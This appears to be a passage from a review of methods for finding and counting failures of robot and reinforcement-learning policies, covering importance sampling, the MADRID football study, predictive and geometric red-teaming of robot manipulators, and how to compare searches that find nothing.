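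Testers can sometimes roughly estimate how often a policy would fail in real use by counting how often each type of scenario occurs there. For example, WEDGE uses a few lines of code to measure how far a robot travels before it sees its target, and the same code could run on real floor plans. If 5% of real routes fell in the range where the robot does badly, testers could multiply that 5% by the failure rate in the range to estimate the share of all real routes that fall in the range and end in failure. The estimate would be accurate only if the generated houses resembled real ones in the other ways that affect the robot.

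### Using one predictor to find and count failures

Uesato and colleagues introduced a method that uses a single failure predictor both to find an agent's failures and to estimate how often they occur. The predictor f(x) estimates the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x, and it learns from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. They tested the method on two agents trained by reinforcement learning, the humanoid that learned to stand and a simulated racing car.

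To find a failure by the humanoid, the program draws 10,000 starting poses and runs only the one with the highest prediction. To estimate the failure rate, it draws poses at their normal frequencies and runs each with probability √f(x). Failures from poses that it rarely runs then count for more:

estimated failure rate = Z × average of [ (1 if the agent failed, otherwise 0) / √f(x) ]

Z is the average of √f(x) over all normal starting poses. For example, the program runs a pose with a predicted risk of 1% one time in ten, and a failure there counts five times as much as one from a pose with a predicted risk of 25%. The square root gives the least noisy estimate if the predictions are correct. Even if they are wrong, the estimate is still right on average, as long as f is above zero for every pose from which the agent can fail.

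This method needed 750 runs to estimate the car's failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, random testing found no failures in 36, so it couldn't rank those versions. The predictor helped to pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would choose. Because reliability rose and fell during training, that version was not simply the latest.

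The method depends on new failures resembling old ones. If the final agent fails in a way that its predecessors never did, the predictor may rate the situations where this happens as low-risk, and the program will rarely run them. The estimate will then usually be too low, but occasionally very high when such a failure turns up.

A search can succeed by finding just one kind of failure, but an estimate of the failure rate has to cover every kind. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates this with a mathematical test problem that has three separate failure regions. One sampling method tended to miss the third region, which biased its estimate of the failure probability.

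### Many failures with one cause

A search that returns 200 failures may have found only one weakness. If a robot mistakes glass doors for openings, a generator can put a glass door in 200 houses and record 200 failures. The count then depends mainly on how long the search ran.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a method for collecting failures that differ from one another. This is the football study that divided the pitch into 160 cells and found a team of agents, TiZero, shooting into its own goal. TiZero had trained by reinforcement learning for 45 days and played better than any earlier system.

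MADRID keeps an archive with a place for each combination of a cell and a reference policy. The 51 reference policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. A scenario consists of the positions of the ball and 20 players, and play lasts for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. In each round, MADRID takes a stored scenario, shifts the positions slightly at random and estimates TiZero's regret:

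estimated regret = (reference policy's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself)

MADRID counts a goal scored as 1 and a goal conceded as −1. It averages four repetitions, then stores the new scenario if its place in the archive is empty or holds a scenario with lower regret. A severe failure in one part of the pitch therefore can't replace a milder one elsewhere.

In about 90% of the scenarios found, a reference policy that is weaker overall did better than TiZero, which shows that the situation could have been played better. Besides the own goals, the researchers found several distinct mistakes when they watched the worst cases:

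- TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside.
- Its defenders always sprinted, and a slow-moving opponent could walk past three of them.
- It shot from narrow angles, or kept the ball when a teammate was better placed.

TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies on average in random scenarios, so the mistakes in the archive don't show that the team is weak. MADRID's scores are probably also somewhat too high because it keeps the highest of many noisy averages.

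MADRID separates failures by the ball's position, so a single flaw in how the policy handles the offside rule can cause failures in many of the archive's 8,160 cells. The number of cells with failures can therefore exceed the number of underlying weaknesses. To count the weaknesses, someone has to group the failures by what went wrong, as Gupta and colleagues did with written explanations, or correct one weakness and see which failures disappear.

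Variety also affects what a policy can learn from its failures. He and colleagues trained a small network to classify points by a simple rule with ten regions of exceptions. One training set covered ten ordinary regions but repeated a single exception region, while the other covered all ten exception regions but repeated a single ordinary one. On the nine exception regions missing from the first set, accuracy was 45% after training on the first set and 77% after training on the second. On ordinary points, it was 92% with the first set and 71% with the second. The two sets were the same size, so the second had less room for varied ordinary examples.

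### Predicted failures on real robots

A failure in a simulator might be due to the simulator rather than the policy. Checking this requires tests outside the search, including tests in conditions where the search predicted success.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicted how changes in a robot's surroundings would affect it without running the robot in them. They start with ordinary camera images and use an image generator to edit them, for example to add a person beside the table. A second model rejects edits that don't match the instruction. The method then compares the policy's internal representation of each edited image with its representations of training images, and flags those that are too far from anything familiar. The threshold is set so that, in ordinary conditions, the share of flagged images matches the known failure rate. The predicted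 success rate in a new condition is then

predicted success = 1 − share of edited images flagged

The researchers tested this on two policies that had learned by imitation to pick up objects and succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. In more than 500 trials, they measured the policies' real success rates under 12 changes to the lighting, table colour, surrounding objects and table height. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10%. The method correctly predicted both this drop and the small effect of a person standing nearby.

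The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to 9 points, so the first result is about as good as this test could show, while the second includes real prediction errors. The correlations between the predicted and actual rankings of the 12 conditions were 0.8 and 0.7.

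Majumdar and colleagues then collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst. Further training on these and the original data raised the policy's success in those conditions by a factor of two to seven. Success also rose by a factor of two to five under other light and table colours where they had collected no new data. They did not compare this with training on the same amount of new data from randomly chosen conditions, so the benefit of targeting is unclear. The method also can't detect changes that don't show up in an image, such as a heavier mug.

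*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) extends the approach by generating video of the whole attempt. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials of policies trained on demonstrations, the simulated success rates ranked the policies nearly correctly but were too low. When the researchers recreated some scenes in which the simulated robot had behaved unsafely, the real robot behaved the same way. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports the opposite error in earlier video simulators, which overstated success, most of all for policies that often failed, because the generated video showed failed grasps succeeding. Simulated rankings therefore seem more trustworthy than simulated failure rates. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that even the rankings may not hold when a policy reaches situations the simulator models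 poorly.

### Changing the shape of an object

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small changes to an object's shape would make a policy fail. A vision-language model is shown pictures of the object and selects points on its surface to move. A search program then moves those points in different ways, trying ten shapes in each of ten rounds and favouring the shapes on which the policy does worst. For comparison, the study also had people select the points.

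The table gives the largest relative drop in performance that each search found.

| Task | Trained by reinforcement learning? | Points chosen by the model | Points chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | no | 76% | 63% |
| Opening a drawer | yes | 62% | 99% |
| Inserting a plug, using positions only | yes | 67% | 74% |
| Inserting a plug, using 3D camera data | yes | 78% | 72% |

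The model did better on two tasks and people did better on the other two. On the drawer task, the model's choices distorted the shape far more than people's choices did but caused less harm. In a further comparison on grasping, the same search with randomly selected points gave a drop of 68%, about 8 points less than with the model's choices. Moving random points without any search gave a drop of 63%, the same as people's choices gave with the search.

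Part of these drops may be due to chance, because each grasping measurement used only 64 attempts. If a policy succeeded half the time on every shape, the lowest of 100 independent measurements would be about 34%, a relative drop of 31%. Measuring the chosen shapes again would remove this error.

Goel and colleagues did this for a few shapes by printing them in plastic and testing them with a real robot. The policy that inserts a plug using only positions succeeded in 90% of 40 attempts with a normal plug, and in 22.5% and 55% with two altered ones. In simulation, its success rates with the altered plugs were 25% and 45%. This is the only study in this section in which a reinforcement-learning policy's failures found in simulation also occurred on a real robot. The result proves that the failures are physically possible, but not that plugs of those shapes are common.

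The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the policy on each altered plug together with the normal one. On the real robot, success with the altered plugs rose from 22.5% to 90% and from 55% to 82.5%. In simulation, one copy's success with the normal plug fell from 96% to 87.5%, although the researchers conclude that performance with it did not suffer. Of the altered plugs, they tested each copy only on the one it was trained with. Like KataGo, the policy might still fail against a new attack, such as a third altered plug shape.

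### Comparing searches, and searches that find nothing

A policy's failure rate under attack depends on how hard the attacker tries. If a robot has a 5% chance of doing something unsafe in a given scene, ten attempts have a 40% chance of showing it at least once. Comparing two policies or two generators therefore requires giving each search the same number of rollouts, and preferably the same computing time and human effort. For example, Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of rollouts needed with the humanoid 3,100-fold, but reduced the time only 61-fold, including the time needed to train the predictor.

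A comparison can be unfair even when the budgets are equal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, placed a hazardous or fragile object near a simulated robot's path and moved it up to ten times until the robot did something unsafe. This worked in 95.5% of cases against the most vulnerable of six robot policies and 64.9% against the least vulnerable, OpenVLA, which was also the weakest at its ordinary tasks. Some hazards arise only after the robot completes an earlier step, which a weak policy may never manage, so a low rate of unsafe behaviour can reflect incompetence. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are similarly flawed because the rates don't measure the same thing.

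The test scenarios should also come from outside the generator that supplied the training. New random seeds are not enough, because the generator will still miss the same kinds of scenario. VILTA's lead over competing methods, for example, was much smaller in ordinary traffic than in traffic edited by its own generator. Recorded situations, scenarios written by people and the output of an unrelated generator are better tests. Testers should keep whole categories of weakness out of training, so that an agent can't pass just because it practised on the same category.

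Researchers should report searches that found nothing. If only successful searches are published, readers can't tell whether a weakness is common among policies or turned up in one search out of twenty.

When a search finds no failures, what that implies about the policy's reliability depends on how the search chose its scenarios. If 3,000 runs contain no failures and their scenarios were sampled as often as they really occur, the failure rate is below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. If a language model chose the scenarios, the same result doesn't establish that limit, because we don't know how often those scenarios really occur. Uesato and colleagues tested a search that reused the starting poses from which the humanoid had fallen during training. For one agent, this search found no falls, although the agent still fell from other poses.

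A search that finds no failures is more informative if the same search can find a weakness that testers already know about. Testers could check this by running it, with the same budget, on an earlier version of the policy that fails in a known way. If the search misses that failure, finding none in the current version is little evidence that the current version is reliable.
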